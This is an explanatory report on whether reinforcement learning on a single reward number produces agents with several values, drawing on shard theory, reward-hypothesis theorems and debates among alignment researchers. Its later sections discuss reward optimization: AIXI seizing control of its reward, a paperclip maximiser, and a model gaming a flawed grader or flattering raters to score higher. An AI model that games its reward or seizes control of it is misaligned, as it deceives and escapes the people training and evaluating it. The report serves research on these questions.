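# Whether training on a single scalar signal produces agents with plural values

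## The question: one number in training, how many values in the agent?

Reinforcement learning trains computer systems by trial and error. The system acts, a scoring procedure turns the outcome into a number called the reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the system so that behaviour that earned high rewards becomes more likely. Engineers have used it to train game-playing programs and robots, and it is now a standard stage in building large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents.

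The reward is a scalar, meaning a single number rather than separate scores for separate qualities. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, who work on AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend), argue that this one signal can produce an agent with many values, each active in its own kind of situation. They think reward shapes a learner's internal drives without becoming its goal. Their view contradicts the natural assumption that a system trained on one number will want one thing, most obviously the number itself. Supporters often cite evolution, which selected for reproductive success and produced humans who love music, friends and food for their own sake.

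Whether training on a single scalar signal can produce an agent with several values depends partly on how training works and partly on how we define having several values.

### How reinforcement learning works

At each step, a reinforcement learner is in some state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. Its policy maps states to actions, or more often to probabilities of actions, and training changes the policy. In supervised learning every example comes with the correct answer, but a reinforcement learner gets only a number for how well things went and has to try other actions to find out what would have gone better.

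Many actions pay off late, so the algorithms aim at the return, the sum of the rewards from a given moment on, with distant rewards usually counting for less. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey of the methods that developers use on language models, define it in the standard way:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here R₁ is the next reward, R₂ is the one after it, and γ (the discount factor) is a number from 0 to 1. Suppose a maze gives a reward of 1 at the exit and 0 everywhere else, and γ is 0.9. Reaching the exit on the third step gives a return of 0.9 × 0.9 × 1, or 0.81, while reaching it on the tenth gives about 0.39. The learner therefore learns to take short routes, even though the reward at the exit is the same however long the route. The formal aim is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

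A "single scalar signal" means that the learner receives one number at a time, with no separate channels for, say, honesty and helpfulness. It may receive millions of these rewards during training. This report uses "values" in the everyday sense, to mean the things an agent cares about. In the technical literature, however, the value of a state is the return the learner can expect from it, which is a forecast of reward.

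The reward usually arrives after a long run of actions, so the algorithm has to determine which of them to strengthen, a process called credit assignment. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, gives the example of a person eating pizza with friends. The taste releases reward in the brain, and credit assignment then identifies the thoughts and decisions that led there and makes each of them more likely in similar situations. None of those thoughts ("it will be fun to see my friends", "the shop is nearby", "the slice is close to my mouth, so take a bite") is about reward.

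A language model fits the same scheme. It writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025), an introductory paper, therefore uses "model" and "policy" interchangeably. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. Yang and colleagues describe the usual arrangement, in which the reward stays at zero until the response is complete. The reward is then a single number, which might be 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, or a score from a reward model, a second network trained to predict which responses people prefer.

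What the number does to the model is simple. *REAL* (2026), a paper on training language models to act as judges, sets out a common version in which the whole response counts as one action and the reward acts as a multiplier:

change in parameters = step size × reward × direction that makes this response more likely

A large model has billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network, and the direction is a list with an entry for each one. The reward multiplies every entry by the same number, so it can only make the whole update larger or smaller or, if negative, reverse it. How much each parameter changes relative to the others depends on what the network computed while it wrote this response to this prompt. The same reward can therefore strengthen some parts of the network when the response is a poem and quite different parts when it is a proof.

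GRPO, a widely used algorithm, draws several responses to the same prompt and compares each one's reward with the group's average. If four attempts at a mathematics problem earn 1, 1, 0 and 0, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each correct attempt gets (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1 and each wrong one gets −1. If all four fail, they all match the mean and the model learns nothing from the problem. Every token in an attempt receives the same figure, whether it belongs to the decisive step or to padding. Yang and colleagues call this uniform credit a central limitation and list methods that estimate each token's own contribution. Still, padding turns up in failed attempts too, so its gains and losses roughly cancel over many samples. The algorithm strengthens whatever reliably accompanies success, whether or not the designers had it in mind.

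A language model has already learned a lot by the time developers train it on reward. They first pretrain it to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, then fine-tune it on instructions paired with good responses. In a 2023 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI alignment, Pope said that most of the system's cognition comes from prediction, and that a little reinforcement learning on top directs it in useful ways. "A little" is now out of date, since by 2026 Yang and colleagues described reinforcement learning as a central component of the whole process.

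A model pretrained on millions of accounts of friendship, ambition and guilt may already have several motives before its first reward, so any plural values in the finished model need not have come from reward. An agent that starts from random parameters gives a cleaner test of whether reward produces them. Turner, whose essay concerns policy-gradient methods (those that adjust the policy directly, as GRPO does), acknowledged not having analysed the effects of pretraining.

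### The argument in four steps

The case for plural values runs as follows.

1. The reward is one number.
2. The trained agent does not take that number as its goal.
3. Separate drives form instead, out of different kinds of rewarded experience.
4. Those drives last as the agent learns more and becomes more capable.

If all four hold, training on a single scalar signal produces an agent with plural values.

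Step 1 only describes the set-up, but it also makes the conclusion surprising. Textbooks describe the reinforcement learner as maximizing reward, which easily suggests an agent that wants nothing else. Turner calls such an agent a reward optimizer and defines it by its choices. It reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task (for example, without eating the pizza) to doing the task without getting reward. An agent can meet this definition without having any explicit idea of reward.

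Turner expects generally intelligent agents to have "secondary, relatively weaker values around reward" but denies that reward will be their primary motive. Step 2 requires only the weaker claim that reward is not the agent's sole goal. An agent that wanted reward above all, but also wanted company a little for its own sake, would still have two values.

Step 3 needs its own argument, because a learner that does not pursue reward may still pursue only one other thing, such as the exit of every maze. Pope and Turner argue for this step with shard theory, their account of how credit assignment builds drives that different situations activate. Step 4 does not follow from step 3. A mixture of drives halfway through training might later give way to a single one, perhaps because others can exploit an agent whose drives conflict. If step 2 fails, the agent is a pure reward optimizer. If step 3 fails,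 it has some other single goal. If step 4 fails, it has several drives during training but ends up with one.

### What counts as a value, and what counts as several

An agent pursues a final value for its own sake and an instrumental value because it leads to something else. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, calls these "terminal" and "instrumental" goals and observes that reward functions often mix the two. For example, a designer who wants a tidy house may award points for every object put away, though putting objects away is only a means to tidiness. The reward is therefore a poor guide to what the designer ultimately wants, and an even worse guide to what the trained agent wants.

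An agent has plural values if it has two or more final values and pursues none of them only as a means to another. A final value can also be a means to other things. Most people's friends are sometimes useful to them, but friendship is still a final value for them if they would keep their friends without that benefit.

One way to test whether an agent values something for its own sake is to cut the link between that thing and whatever it seems to serve, then see whether the agent still pursues it. The agent must know the link is gone and have time to adjust, since it might otherwise persist out of ignorance or habit.

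The test assumes that desires show in action, which not all philosophers accept. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory is that to desire something is to be disposed to act so as to bring it about. The simplest version implies that a woman who stutters desires to stutter, so defenders usually define the disposition in terms of belief: the agent is disposed to do whatever it believes is likely to bring the thing about. The philosopher Timothy Schroeder instead holds that to desire something is to use representations of it to drive reward-based learning. Applied to a reinforcement learner, his theory would shift attention from the trained policy to whatever the scoring procedure detects, and a policy that had stopped learning might count as having no desires, however purposefully it behaved. The action-based theory, with its clause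 about belief, suits the dispute about reward better because that dispute is about what trained agents will do.

Moral philosophers also debate plurality. Their debate is about what is valuable, while the question about trained agents is what they in fact pursue, but some of the distinctions apply to both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) describes monists as holding that there is one ultimate value, and pluralists as holding that there are several, which do not reduce to each other or to some "supervalue". It also distinguishes plurality at the foundation from plurality at the level of choice. Someone may weigh friendship against knowledge every day and still think both good only because of the happiness they bring. A monist may even advise people to deliberate in terms of several values, arguing that those who constantly aim at the best consequences often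 fail to get them. Similarly, an agent may follow many rules of thumb and mention many goals in its reasoning while having one final value.

It is also easy to mistake several values for one. "Well-being" looks like the name of one thing, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it may be shorthand for pleasure, health, a sense of achievement and so on. A theory on which only well-being matters would then be monist in name only. Similarly, a chatbot whose one aim is supposedly helpfulness has two values if it gives weight to both candour and kindness for their own sake when they call for different replies.

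### One value, or two on one scale

Whether an agent has plural values depends only on how many things it pursues for their own sake. People easily confuse this with three other properties: how many signals trained the agent, whether its values are context-bound (strong in some situations, weak or absent in others), and whether one utility function can describe its choices. A utility function assigns a number to every outcome so that the agent always picks the available outcome with the highest number.

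A trader who buys bread and books only to sell them at a profit has one final value, profit, despite seeming to want two kinds of thing. If the trader hears that nobody will buy bread tomorrow, the bread orders stop, because bread was only a means to profit. This could be true even if the trader had learned the business from two teachers, one who gave marks for dealing in bread and one who gave separate marks for dealing in books. Training on two signals can therefore produce an agent with one final value.

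Now take an agent that cares about friendship and music at a fixed rate of exchange. An evening with friends is worth three concerts to it, always and everywhere, and its choices maximize a simple sum:

utility = 3 × evenings with friends + 1 × concerts

An agent that will give up two concerts for an evening with friends, but not four, compares the two on a common scale. It still has two values, because it would go to concerts that did nothing for its friendships and see friends who never went to concerts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites James Griffin as one pluralist who denies that plural values must be impossible to rank against each other, as some philosophers believe. Mason (2023), in *Notes to Value Pluralism*, attributes to Griffin the view that we desire irreducibly plural things, so from our own point of view there are plural values.

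Someone may object that the agent wants the total, and wants friends and music only for what they add to it. Offering the agent a device that raises the total without providing friends or music would settle the matter. If the agent has two values, it has no use for the device, because the total was only an observer's record of how much it likes each thing. If it takes the device and keeps using it at the expense of friends and concerts, it has one value, the total. Turner's definition of a reward optimizer has the same form, with reward in place of the total.

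### When the weights shift with the situation

Suppose another agent cares about company and accomplishment, in proportions that depend on where it is. Option A offers 2 units of company and 1 of accomplishment, written (2,1), and option B offers (1,2). At work the agent's weights are (1,4), so accomplishment counts four times as much as company. At home the weights are (4,1).

| Situation | A = (2,1) | B = (1,2) | Choice |
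|---|---|---|---|
| At work, weights (1,4) | 1×2 + 4×1 = 6 | 1×1 + 4×2 = 9 | B |
| At home, weights (4,1) | 4×2 + 1×1 = 9 | 4×1 + 1×2 = 6 | A |

No utility function over A and B alone fits these choices, because it would have to rank B higher to explain the choice at work and A higher to explain the choice at home. One might conclude that no single utility function describes the agent, and therefore that it must have plural values.

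Both conclusions are premature. If the context counts as part of the outcome, there are four outcomes, which can be given the values 6 for A at work, 9 for B at work, 9 for A at home and 6 for B at home. In each place, the agent picks the option with the higher value, so one function describes everything it does.

This manoeuvre works for any agent that would choose the same way again in exactly the same situation, even a thermostat. If we assign 1 to whatever the agent chooses in that situation and 0 to whatever it passes up, the agent maximizes a utility function. The manoeuvre therefore can't distinguish agents with one value from agents with many. The notes to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry mention a parallel in ethics, where some have argued that consequentialism is trivial because one can restate every moral theory as a theory about producing the best outcomes.

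The four numbers also contain less information than they seem to. Adding 100 to both figures for work would not change the agent's choices at work or at home. The comparison between A at home and B at work matters only when the agent can also choose where to be. If a utility function fits those choices too, the agent's choices are consistent, but they could be consistent whether the agent has one value or ten.

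The reversal between work and home does not prove plurality either. In each of two towns, the trader chooses between A, which is two loaves and one book, and B, which is one loaf and two books. In the university town a loaf brings a profit of 1 and a book a profit of 4. In the harbour town these profits are swapped. The trader takes B in the university town and A in the harbour town, each time making 9 instead of 6. The arithmetic is the same as before, and the trader wants only profit. Someone with only a record of the choices could not tell this trader from a lover of bread and books whose tastes change from town to town. If resale were banned, the trader would lose interest in both options, while the lover of bread and books would keep choosing as before.

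The trader is a fair analogy for what training might produce. Reward depends on the state as well as the action, and a language model's state includes the prompt, so one scoring procedure can favour bluntness in a code review and gentleness in a letter of condolence. A model whose behaviour varies this way may have values that apply only in certain contexts, or it may have a single value, such as approval, and a good sense of what gets approval in each context.

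### A looser sense of "value"

Pope and Turner use the word "value" in a looser sense. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a short summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), where Turner was then a postdoc, describes their view that human values are "contextually activated influences on decision-making" formed by reinforcement. Pope and Turner call these influences shards. In CHAI's example, a person sees a friend smile, the brain's reward centre responds, and credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to meet the friend or tell a joke. Many such episodes produce an influence on choice that is active only in some situations.

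Plurality is much easier to establish on this usage. An agent needs only two learned influences that are active in different situations, whether or not it pursues anything for its own sake. Years of profit may have taught the trader to press the crust at the baker's stall and to check the binding in the bookshop. These habits would count as two values, because each is a contextual influence on choice that past reward has strengthened. By the stricter definition, the trader still has one value. A reader who accepts step 3 of the argument in the loose sense has therefore not accepted that reward produces several final values.

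On AXRP, Pope narrowed the notion somewhat, describing human values as a bias in which plans come to mind and preferences between those plans. Someone considering how to get a person's mother out of a burning building thinks first of a rescue by the fire brigade, and hardly ever of an explosion that throws her body clear. The host, Daniel Filan, objected that what comes to mind also depends on what one has done before and what would be easy, and that much of this seems to have little to do with values. Pope replied that values differ from these other influences largely because other people and the person who holds them endorse them. Most of us would happily take a pill that made us better at one programming language than another, but not one that made us stop being good people.

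Requiring endorsement excludes many habits, but it doesn't distinguish ends from means. An accountant may fully endorse double-checking every column but do it only to get a correct total. A smoker may crave cigarettes for their own sake and wish the craving gone.

The loose usage still has some merit. A learning algorithm can directly strengthen influences on choice, and in familiar situations these may be enough to predict what an agent will do. The stricter notion is useful when circumstances change. If bread stops being profitable, a trader who understands the market will stop buying it despite years of reward for doing so, while an agent that has come to value bread for itself will keep buying it.

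## How many considerations a single reward number can combine

A scalar reward is one number, but the procedure that computes it can take many things into account. A developer training a language model might run the model's code against a set of tests, use a reward model to predict how much people would like the answer, have another model grade it against written rules, and add up the results:

reward = 0.5 × share of tests passed + 0.3 × predicted preference + 0.2 × rule score

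Suppose a reward gives a weight of 0.5 to the share of tests passed, 0.3 to a preference score and 0.2 to a score for following rules. An answer that passes every test but scores only 0.2 for preference and 0.5 on the rules earns 0.50 + 0.06 + 0.10 = 0.66. An answer that passes 60% of the tests and scores 0.8 and 0.6 earns 0.30 + 0.24 + 0.12, which is also 0.66. Nobody could tell from the reward alone which answer had the better code. Over thousands of answers, though, working code and agreeable prose each raise the reward on average, so training can strengthen whatever produces each of them.

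Suppose the finished model cares about working code, pleasing people and following rules, each for its own sake. Training on a single scalar would then have produced an agent with three values, but the developer put all three into the reward formula. The conclusion of the four-step argument would be true but not very surprising. It would be much more surprising if several values arose from a reward that measured only one thing.

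A single reward can also combine separate goals in simple control problems. Friedman and Fontaine (2018), in *Generalizing Across Multi-Objective Reward Functions in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to move a particle along a line to a target. At every step before arrival, the agent lost 1 point for time and up to 1 point for fuel, depending on how hard it accelerated. The reward was a weighted sum of the two scores. With equal weights, a step at 0.4 of full acceleration earns 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × (−0.4) = −0.7. As the weight on time rose, the agent generally arrived sooner and burned more fuel. With no weight on time, the best policy is to stay still, because moving uses fuel.

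### Whether reward is enough

*Reward is Enough* (2021), by David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton, hypothesises that we can understand intelligence, and abilities such as perception, language and social intelligence, as serving to maximise a scalar reward. In one example, an agent receives +1 for every round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it might have to learn how tides move pebbles, persuade people to help and build a corporation.

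This hypothesis is about abilities. A pebble collector that founds a corporation purely to get pebbles has many skills and one final value, like the trader in bread and books. So Silver and his co-authors could be right about intelligence even if scalar reward doesn't produce plural values. They also allowed the reward itself to be a weighted sum of several objectives.

In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) accepted that a scalar could suffice for some abilities, including imitation and acquiring knowledge, but argued that it could not suffice for all of intelligence. They argued that weighted sums miss some good compromises between objectives, and that some priorities do not fit on a single scale. They also argued that a learner that receives only the total has no basis for adapting when priorities change, while one that receives separate scores can learn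 about each in advance. Friedman and Fontaine's work supports this. Their agent could adjust to new weights without retraining, but only because the algorithm had separate time and fuel scores and could recalculate the total under many weights.

Their last objection was about safety. The pebble collector reminded them of the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine told to make paperclips enslaves humanity and uses up all available resources. They thought separate objectives would make such an agent easier to correct and its decisions easier to explain.

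Vamplew and colleagues granted that an agent trained on one scalar might construct several internal reward signals of its own, as natural selection, which they describe as having a single objective, produced animals with several drives. Plural values would then arise during learning. The researchers doubted that this was a practical way to build such agents, because the agent would have to modify its own internal structure, and they preferred to design in separate objectives. But ordinary training already modifies a neural network's parameters, so separate drives may not require any special self-modification.

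### What a weighted sum misses

To illustrate the complaint about missed compromises, suppose a cleaning robot can spend the whole day downstairs, the whole day upstairs, or half the day on each floor. Splitting the day wastes time because someone has to carry the robot upstairs and set it up again. The owner scores each floor out of 10.

| Plan for the day | Downstairs | Upstairs | Sum with equal weights | Lower of the two scores |
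|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downstairs all day | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Upstairs all day | 0 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Split the day | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Even with unequal weights, no weighted sum ranks the split day first, although neither of the other plans beats it on both floors. If downstairs has weight w and upstairs has weight 1 − w, the full day downstairs earns 10w, the full day upstairs earns 10(1 − w), and the split day earns 4. One of the two weights is always at least 0.5, so one of the full-day plans always earns at least 5.

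A reward equal to the lower of the two scores does rank it first, with 4 against 0 and 0, and is still a single number. The example therefore counts against weighted sums, not against scalar rewards in general.

Over a whole year, however, a robot that alternates between floors averages 5 on each, which is better for both floors than the 4 it would average by splitting each day between them. An owner who cares about the lower of the two yearly averages should want it to alternate. But the daily reward is 0 for every day of alternation and 4 for every split day, so it favours splitting.

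The owner ranks alternating first, splitting second and staying on one floor last. No other daily reward that depends only on that day's plan can produce this ranking. The average reward from alternating is halfway between the rewards for the two full-day plans, so it cannot be higher than both, as the ranking requires. The owner could avoid this problem by treating the year as one long episode and giving a reward at the end equal to the lower of the two yearly totals. The signal would still be a scalar, but the robot would receive only one reward a year to learn from.

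The difference depends on whether one combines the scores within each episode and then averages the results, or averages each score over many episodes and then combines the averages. The order does not matter for a weighted sum, but when the combined score is the lower of the two, alternation gets 0 in the first case and 5 in the second. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compare 17 ways of specifying an objective in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, and count these two orders as separate ways. They argue that none is both dominant in what it can express and straightforward to optimise with current methods.

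The right order depends on what the designer cares about. Alternating is fine for floors. A chatbot that is brutally frank with half its users and flatters the other half also scores well on average for both candour and kindness, but no user gets a reply that is both candid and kind.

### Which goals a reward can express

Sutton's reward hypothesis is that maximising the expected sum of a scalar reward captures everything we mean by goals and purposes. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that whether this is true depends on what counts as a goal. If a goal is one fixed way of acting, the hypothesis is trivially true. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) describes a suitable reward, which gives +1 whenever the agent takes the desired action in a state and −1 whenever it takes any other. A designer could use this reward to train an agent to copy a person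 with a dozen values, provided that person always did the same thing in the same state. The reward would then reflect the combined effect of all twelve values on the person's actions, without specifying any of the values themselves.

A more demanding version treats a goal as a ranking of possible histories, that is, sequences of observations and actions, and of gambles between them. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, proved that a reward can express such a ranking exactly when it meets five conditions:

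- **Completeness.** Given any two options, the ranking puts one above the other or counts them as equal.
- **Transitivity.** If A is at least as good as B, and B as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Independence.** If A is better than B, then a gamble between A and C is better than a gamble between B and C at the same odds.
- **Continuity.** If B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
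- **Temporal γ-indifference.** Putting the same experience before two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a fixed factor between 0 and 1, which depends only on that experience.

The first four are the standard axioms of expected utility theory, and they guarantee that we can give every history a number. That number might depend on the whole history in a way that no step-by-step reward could reproduce. The fifth condition ensures that it builds up from Markov rewards, meaning rewards that depend only on the latest observation and action:

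worth of a history = reward for its first step + γ × worth of the rest

Here γ can differ from one step to another, unlike the constant discount factor in the standard return.

None of the five conditions limits how many things a goal may be about. The agent with a fixed rate of exchange between friends and concerts can satisfy all five conditions. So the theorem doesn't imply that an agent whose goals fit a scalar reward has only one value.

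A single reward number cannot represent the preferences of some kinds of pluralist. A person who thinks that neither justice nor mercy outranks the other, and that they are not equal either, violates completeness. A person who would refuse even the slightest extra risk of an accident for any gain in speed violates continuity, which requires that some risk be small enough to accept. The robot's owner violates independence. The owner considers always cleaning downstairs and always cleaning upstairs equally bad, because each leaves one floor with 0. Independence implies that an even mixture of the two is just as bad, but the owner prefers the mixture because each floor then averages 5.

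Bowling and colleagues discuss a driverless taxi that has to balance safety, punctuality and energy use. Some researchers would give it a separate reward for each, or have it maximise one while keeping the others within limits. Separate rewards can express goals that a single reward can't, but Bowling and colleagues note that these goals violate at least one of the five conditions. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns that designers who write a goal as a reward give up incomparable and incommensurable aims, often without noticing.

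A reward that depends only on the current state and action cannot express some other goals. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an agent on a grid that must always move in the same direction, no matter which. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) explains why a reward based only on the current square and move cannot capture this task. If always going north and always going east are both optimal, then a step in either direction is optimal on any square, so an agent that zigzags between north and east does just as well. For the same reason, no such reward makes playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy.

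Such failures are common. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in tiny worlds, most with four states and three actions, and checked whether any Markov reward made exactly those policies optimal. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no such reward, and the share without one rose as the acceptable policies became less alike. When a suitable reward existed, their algorithm found it efficiently.

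Giving the agent a memory often removes this limitation. If the state includes the direction of the last step, a reward of 1 for repeating that direction captures the grid task. A language model's state already includes this kind of memory, and its reward can depend on the whole reply, so the limitation matters little within a single reply. It still applies to goals about the mix of replies across conversations, such as giving each of two equally good answers half the time.

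These results all concern what a designer can specify with a reward, assuming the agent will maximise it. Abel and colleagues explicitly left aside how reward shapes learning. If training shapes an agent without making it maximise reward, the agent could have incomparable values that no reward expresses, or only one value when the reward expressed five.

### Four needs, with one number or four

*Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) compared a learner that received one combined reward with one that had a separate module for each need. The agents moved around a small grid with four resources, each concentrated in a different place. Each agent had four internal levels, comparable to blood sugar or hydration. A level rose when the agent stood near its matching resource and otherwise fell by 0.004 a step. Each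 level started at 0.5, with a target of 5. The agent could see its four levels and the nearby squares, and had a single life of 30,000 steps in which to learn.

The single learner was one neural network. Its reward was the reduction in a total "drive", calculated from how far each level was from its target:

drive = √(deviation₁⁴ + deviation₂⁴ + deviation₃⁴ + deviation₄⁴)

The fourth powers give most of the weight to the most urgent need. If one level is 4 short, another is 1 short and the rest are on target, the drive is √257, or about 16.03. Reducing the larger shortfall from 4 to 3 earns a reward of 6.98, while eliminating the smaller one earns 0.03. If the two shortfalls are swapped, the rewards for correcting each level are swapped too. A designer can therefore send the learner a single number that reflects several needs and priorities that shift with the situation.

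The modular learner had four networks, each with a reward based on a different need. Each network estimated how good every possible move was for that need. The agent added the four estimates for each move and, apart from occasional random moves, took the move with the highest total. Both learners had about 1.09 million adjustable parameters.

The single learner brought all four levels close to their targets, so one number was enough to train it to manage four needs. But it depended on a long opening phase of mostly random movement, and did better as the researchers lengthened that phase towards 10,000 steps. The modular learner did as well as the best single learners, or better, with an opening phase of one step. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that this is because, while one need drives the agent's behaviour, the other modules learn about places the agent would not have visited to meet their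 needs.

In another test they ran 50 copies of each learner and, halfway through its life, fixed one level at 20. In the single learner the other three levels moved away from their targets and did not clearly recover, while the modular learner kept them steady. Some of this difference may come from the reward formula. A level stuck at 20 is 15 above its target and adds 15⁴, or 50,625, to the sum under the square root. Before the change, reducing another deviation from 2 to 1 earned 3 if everything else was on target, but afterwards it earned only about 0.03. The single learner therefore lost most of its signal for correcting the other levels, in addition to facing an unfamiliar situation, while the modules' rewards for those levels stayed the same.

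*Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), the follow-up in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, tested agents in more environments. It again found that modular agents were more robust to change, and that they also performed well as the number of needs grew.

In both designs, the researchers chose the needs. The modular learner also had a separate signal for each need, which training on a single scalar rules out by definition. The single learner's results give no sign that it found a division of labour as useful as the modular learner's within its 30,000 steps, though one might hope that a single network would divide itself into modules because modules work better.

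### A reward that tracks one thing

To show that plural values arise in learning, an experimenter needs a reward that tracks only one thing. The experimenter can check this by holding that thing fixed and seeing whether anything else changes the reward. An agent rewarded only for the number of round pebbles it collects gets the same reward for the same number, whether it walked or sailed, alone or with others. Human approval fails this check as a reward for accuracy, because people may prefer the kinder or shorter of two equally accurate answers. A model trained on their preferences could learn to favor kindness or brevity directly from the reward.

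The discount factor can also add a second consideration. In the maze, it favoured quick exits. If the learner came to like short routes for their own sake, the experimenter would have to count speed as something the set-up had favoured all along.

An experimenter can make the learner's environment as varied as they like. An agent rewarded only for collecting pebbles may need boats on one coast and helpers on another, and these different needs could lead it to develop separate drives. Suppose the agent started from random parameters and, after training, still seeks company when it knows company will bring no pebbles and has had time to adjust to that. It would then value company even though nobody had written that value into the reward.

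## The argument that reward shapes a learner without becoming its goal

An agent rewarded for collecting pebbles might come to care about pebbles, boats or company. It might also come to care only about the reward. It would then have one final value, and the argument for plural values would fail at its second step. The best-known argument against expecting this outcome is Turner's 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*.

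The argument has four premises. First, reward changes the policy through the update rule, which doesn't by itself make reward the policy's goal. Second, training that selects for reward selects equally for whatever always accompanies reward. Third, early in training, the learner has no thoughts about reward that the updates could strengthen. Fourth, an agent that already values something else has reason not to turn itself into a reward optimizer. Critics object to all four, and Turner has withdrawn the third for language models.

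### Reward in the update rule

REINFORCE, a 1992 algorithm from which many current methods descend, shows most simply what reward does to a policy. It is the multiplier rule for language models from earlier, written in symbols:

θ ← θ + α R ∇ log π(a|s)

Here θ is the policy's parameters, α is the step size, R is the reward and π(a|s) is the probability that the policy gave to action a in state s. The gradient ∇ log π(a|s) is the direction of change in θ that makes that action more likely.

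Take a policy that chooses between left and right and has just two parameters, a score for each. It turns the scores into probabilities like this:

probability of left = e^(left score) / (e^(left score) + e^(right score))

Both scores start at 0, so each action has a probability of 0.50. The policy happens to go left and receives a reward of 1. The direction for the chosen action is 1 minus its probability, or +0.5, and the direction for the other action is the negative of its probability, or −0.5. With a step size of 1, the scores become 0.5 and −0.5, and the probability of going left rises to 0.73. A reward of 0 would have changed nothing, and a reward of −1 would have lowered the probability to 0.27.

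The trained policy consists of the scores 0.5 and −0.5, and neither represents reward. If the experimenter stops training and moves the reward to the right, the policy will still choose left 73% of the time. Turner therefore suggests replacing the word "reward", which has overtones of pleasure, with "cognition-updater". Turner originally wrote in the essay that reward strengthens the computations that came before it, but corrected this in November 2022 because it is not true of every algorithm. Turner now says that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation.

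This premise refutes the idea that reinforcement learners aim at reward by definition, but some may still learn to. A large network can compute far more than two scores, and it might compute which action will earn the most reward. If that computation leads to rewarded actions, the same formula will strengthen it. Turner accepts this. Someone who goes out for pizza thinking "this will activate my reward circuitry", and enjoys it, becomes a little more likely to act on such thoughts in future.

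### Systems that plan for reward

Some systems do search for reward. The clearest case is AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every possible course of action and picks the one with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it. Turner's essay grants that AIXI would seize control of its reward but denies that real learners approximate it.

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, is a harder case. Before each move it simulates many possible continuations, and a neural network trained on earlier games estimates who will win from the positions it reaches. Gwern Branwen, a writer on machine learning, argues that such a system optimizes reward. The longer it searches, the more of its simulated games reach a final result, so errors in the network's estimates matter less. Programs of this type will give up pieces or territory to make a win safer, even though capturing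 pieces usually goes along with winning. Turner replies that much of AlphaZero's skill comes from the learned estimates, which may track something that accompanied reward in the past, but agrees that a system optimizes reward if most of its power comes from searching directly for reward. Ordinary games can't settle the disagreement, because winning and getting the reward are the same event.

In September 2023 Turner added a note saying that the essay addresses model-free policy gradient methods, which don't use a model to predict what each action would lead to. REINFORCE and PPO, a later refinement, are both examples. Turner has since said that only the analysis was limited to these methods and that the lesson applies more widely.

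Branwen thinks the essay is wrong even about model-free methods, because they can train a network that does its own planning. Suppose the left of two levers pays out. A simple network trained with REINFORCE learns to pull the left lever, and keeps pulling it if the payout moves to the right one after training. A model-free method can also train a network that has a memory and a record of its past rewards, with the payout switching levers often during training. After training ends, this network will pull the wrong lever perhaps five times following a switch and then change to the other, with no further update to its parameters.

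This is a good reason to look at the trained policy rather than the algorithm's name. It is less clear that the second network is a reward optimizer in Turner's sense. Its whole task is to pull the lever that gives reward, so it never has to choose between getting reward without doing the task and doing the task without getting reward.

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who models the human brain as roughly a model-based reinforcement learner, prefers a weaker claim than Turner's, that a trained agent may or may not end up pursuing reward. If an agent's first few rewards all come when it completes a task, Byrnes thinks it might come to want task completion, reward, or both to different degrees, and that it is hard to predict which. An agent that wanted both for their own sake would have plural values.

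### Selecting for reward and for what goes with it

Training keeps whatever earns high reward, but Turner argues that this doesn't mean it must eventually produce agents that want reward. In Turner's view, the same reasoning would wrongly imply that evolution, by selecting for inclusive fitness (a measure of how far a trait spreads its genes), produced creatures that aim at inclusive fitness.

Turner also has a more direct answer. Suppose an agent gets reward if and only if it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around. An agent that wants reward, one that wants to reach the goal and one that wants to touch red things will all behave identically, so they will score the same. Selecting for reward therefore selects just as strongly for reaching the goal and for touching red things, and gives reward-seekers no advantage.

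The weak point is the "if and only if". Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, objected that reward would have to match task completion perfectly in practice, which is an extremely strong condition. Suppose an automated grader has the wrong answer on file for 5 questions out of 100. A model that always gives the true answer scores 95, while one that predicts and gives the grader's answer scores 100. The same applies when people do the grading, if a model can nearly always score a little higher by predicting what the rater will like.

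Byrnes replied that a small advantage in score need not be decisive. Algorithms often include terms that favour some policies for reasons unrelated to reward, such as a penalty for moving far from the starting model. Some policies may also be easier to reach from where the learner begins. An imperfect match gives reward-seeking an advantage, but whether it prevails depends on the size of the mismatch, the length of training and the other pressures on the network.

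### Whether thoughts about reward come early enough

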